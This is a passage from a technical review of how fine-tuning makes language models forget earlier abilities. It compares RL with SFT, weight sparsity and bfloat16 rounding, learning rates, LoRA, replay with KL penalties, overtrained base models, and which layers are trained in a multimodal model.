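Other results fit Shenfeld and colleagues' rule even less well. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on another, though with only six runs for each combination of model and task. Rojas Nunez and colleagues describe an RL model that kept more of its old abilities than the SFT model despite a larger KL from the base. But they defined KL on the old tasks and started RL from the SFT model, so this isn't a direct test of the rule.

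Even a perfect rule of this kind would predict only the amount of forgetting, not which abilities or components it affects.

### Does RL change fewer weights?

RL also appears to make narrower changes to the network. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared public models before and after each training stage. RL, which in this paper includes preference methods such as DPO, left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for SFT.

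Nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of the changed weights, and the updates had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. So the updates were concentrated in a small fraction of the individual weights, but spread across layers and directions.

The number format may explain much of why RL leaves so many weights unchanged. These models store weights in bfloat16, a low-precision format. A weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, and any change smaller than half a step is rounded away. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their RL training in the more precise float32 format, the models performed identically, but no weights stayed unchanged. RL therefore probably makes many changes that are too small for bfloat16 to record, rather than changing only a few weights.

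Mukherjee and colleagues found that the same weights tend to change across training runs. Two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. Rounding might also contribute to this overlap, because bfloat16 has finer steps for smaller weights, so the same small weights would change more easily in every run.

The paper suggests that RL may preserve old abilities because it changes fewer weights, but it didn't measure forgetting. The float32 result makes that explanation unlikely. Both the number of weights changed and the amount of forgetting depend more clearly on how similar the training answers are to the model's own output. SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged.

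### Learning rate, training steps and LoRA rank

A lower learning rate usually reduces forgetting, but a fair comparison has to let each model learn the same amount. Marek and colleagues pretrained models of 6 million weights to the same loss on English, then fine-tuned each on Spanish until it reached a fixed target. Models with lower learning rates forgot less English, but once the rate was low, halving it again doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting.

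Larger models don't always reach the target performance at a low learning rate. When Chen and colleagues cut the SFT learning rate to a tenth, the models forgot less but never matched the gain from the original rate, even with ten passes through the data instead of two. So a low learning rate may reduce forgetting partly because the models learn less.

Neither experiment shows where the remaining loss falls. This may depend on the number of fine-tuning steps, because the loss in Palit and colleagues' fact-storing network became less concentrated as fine-tuning went on. Stopping early might therefore make the damage smaller and easier to repair.

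Studies conflict on whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 205-million-weight model on 10 million tokens of mathematical text and found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues had earlier found that LoRA learned less and forgot less. Marek and colleagues used the same low learning rate for both methods, but LoRA often needs a higher one, so their comparison may be biased against LoRA.

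In CapTrack, raising the LoRA rank increased both the gain on legal tasks and the forgetting, so those results don't show whether a higher rank causes more forgetting for the same gain. Rank does affect how the damage is distributed across weight directions, because low-rank updates tend to produce large intruder directions. But one direction can affect many abilities, so a low rank doesn't necessarily limit the loss to a few of them.

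### Replaying old text

Replay means including old material in fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues add a second term to the training loss:

*L*(total) = *L*(new data) + *λ* *L*(replay),

where *λ* sets how strongly the model must preserve its old predictions. The replay term can be the ordinary next-token loss on old text, or the KL divergence from the base model on that text.

In one experiment, a model with 2 million weights learned four tasks in turn, including adding numbers and reversing digits. Without replay, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed each time it learned a new one. When it also replayed examples generated by a frozen copy of itself, it forgot nothing. In the 205-million-weight model, the KL penalty led to the least forgetting of the methods tested, with either real or self-generated text, and next-token replay led to nearly as little. Replay also let the small models learn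 Spanish quickly at a high learning rate without losing much English.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to explain why SFT needs the old examples. The model mixes an old behaviour with a new one and can represent both perfectly, but SFT on new data alone drives the share of the old behaviour to zero because keeping any of it increases the loss. Adding old examples to the training data changes which share minimises the loss. RL can preserve the old behaviour if its target explicitly includes it, but sampling can miss that behaviour once it is rare. If only 1% of the model's answers still show it, a batch of 64 answers has about a 53% chance of containing none, and so gives no signal to keep it.

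These replay results measure how much a model forgets overall, as do the scaling laws of Bethune and colleagues, which predict the average loss on pretraining text. Replay could also make forgetting narrower if it protects only the abilities that the old text exercises. Jin and Ren's chat model may be an example, since replaying original documents did almost nothing to protect its ability to follow instructions. A developer who replays only web text should therefore test chat abilities separately.

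### How the base model was trained

More pretraining makes a model better before fine-tuning, but can make it worse afterwards. For *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned different checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens then scored about 3% worse on a test of chat answers, and 2% worse on science questions, than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They didn't see this reversal in 7-billion-weight OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

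Those checkpoints came from a single run whose learning rate was changing, which could have affected the result. Springer and colleagues therefore trained separate models with 15 to 90 million weights and reduced the learning rate to zero at the end of each run. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights raised perplexity on web text more in models with longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. These increases probably understate the effect, because models with longer pretraining start at a lower perplexity, where the same rise in loss adds less perplexity.

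Their mathematical explanation uses a two-layer linear network, which learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength *σ* removes *σ*² from the error, but noise in the weights can now disturb that pattern too. If the weight matrices have *d* rows and columns and the noise has variance *γ*², learning the pattern changes the noisy network's loss by roughly

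(2*dγ*² − *σ*) *σ*.

If 2*dγ*² is 2, for example, learning a pattern of strength 5 lowers the loss by 15, while learning one of strength 1 raises it by 1. Longer pretraining adds more of these weak patterns, so in this simple network there are more patterns to disturb and the damage gets wider as well as larger. Springer and colleagues didn't check whether the same happens in language models, where they measured average perplexity and benchmark scores.

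Marek and colleagues offer a different explanation, that a small model can run out of spare capacity. They pretrained a 6-million-weight model on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per weight. Even with a KL penalty on old text, it couldn't improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, whereas a model trained on only 20 tokens per weight could. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 was trained on about 870 tokens per weight, so it may still have spare capacity, but some small models have been trained on as many as 60,000.

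The order a model learns tasks in can affect how far damage spreads between them. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, with earlier examples showing which to copy. Some models trained on both tasks equally throughout. Others started with 90% of one task and moved gradually to an even mix. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to refuse one task and keep doing the other.

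Models that had learned the two tasks together also began refusing the task they were supposed to keep, especially early in fine-tuning, while models that had learned one task first rarely did. This is apparently because the models trained on both tasks together used one circuit for both. Disabling their second attention layer lowered accuracy to 52% on one task and 43% on the other. In the models that had learned one task first, it lowered accuracy to 2% on copying the first symbol but left the other task at 99%. Activation patching after fine-tuning showed that refusal used the same components as the original tasks.

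This is unusually direct evidence about how damage spreads, because only the base models differed. Sharing a circuit let the change spread from one ability to another. However, the models were tiny, and the spillover was unwanted refusal rather than lost knowledge. Only 22 of the 100 models in the first group had learned both tasks well enough to include, compared with all 100 in the second.

### Which parts fine-tuning may change

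In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues at the University of Illinois (2025) tested whether the choice of trainable parts affects forgetting in models that answer questions about images. They trained LLaVA-OneVision, whose language part has 7 billion weights, on five tasks in turn: identifying birds, counting objects, answering medical questions, reading text in pictures and telling the time. The table shows, in percentage points, the model's average gain on each task as it learned it and the change in its average on eight other benchmarks at the end.

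| Parts trained | Gain on new tasks | Change on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +29.9 | −27.4 |
| Language part only | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| MLP layers | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| MLP layers except their output weights | +30.5 | −2.1 |
| Attention layers | +24.9 | −0.6 |

Training only the attention layers caused almost no forgetting, but the model learned less, and only about 0.8 billion weights changed, compared with 5.7 billion in the MLP layers. The two MLP rows make a fairer comparison. Freezing the output weights, which determine what each neuron writes to the residual stream, prevented most of the forgetting and reduced learning by only 0.6 points. About 3.8 billion weights could still change, so having fewer trainable weights probably isn't the main reason forgetting fell. Two other models showed the same pattern less strongly. In one, LLaVA-NeXT, freezing the output weights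 cut forgetting from 16.3 to 8.7 points but also reduced learning by 6.9 points.

Zhu and colleagues think much of the apparent forgetting is a bias towards the kind of answer the new task requires. To test this, they had the model describe 100 pictures as it learned to count, and recorded the probability of the most likely number word at each position. When they trained the MLP layers, this probability rose as scores on the other benchmarks fell, and one description read "There are 2 photos in the photo". When they trained only the attention layers, the descriptions stayed detailed and the probability hardly changed. Across methods and checkpoints, the probability and the benchmark scores had a rank correlation of −0.84.

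The correlation alone is weak support, because both measures could depend on the amount of training. The recovery is more convincing, because scores that had fallen after the counting task mostly came back when the model learned to answer medical questions. That would be surprising if training on counting had erased the underlying abilities. A KL penalty that kept the model close to its earlier predictions also prevented most of the loss, even though Zhu and colleagues applied it only to the counting data. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' claim that forgetting depends on how much the model changes on the new task.

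Answer format may also explain why training on some tasks did more harm than training on others. When Zhu and colleagues trained the MLP layers on one task at a time, training on counting lowered scores on the other benchmarks by 4.0 points, and training on telling the time lowered them by 3.1. Training on bird identification didn't lower them at all, although it improved the model's score on that task by 36.4 points. The model had to answer the bird questions with the letter of an option, as it does on several of the other benchmarks.

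A layer-by-layer attribution of the logits assigned most of the shift to the MLP layers, so the bias seems to be concentrated in one type of component. The attribution doesn't show how many neurons produce the bias. A simple bias is also unlikely to explain most forgetting after broader training, given how little Yang's fixed corrections for common tokens recovered.
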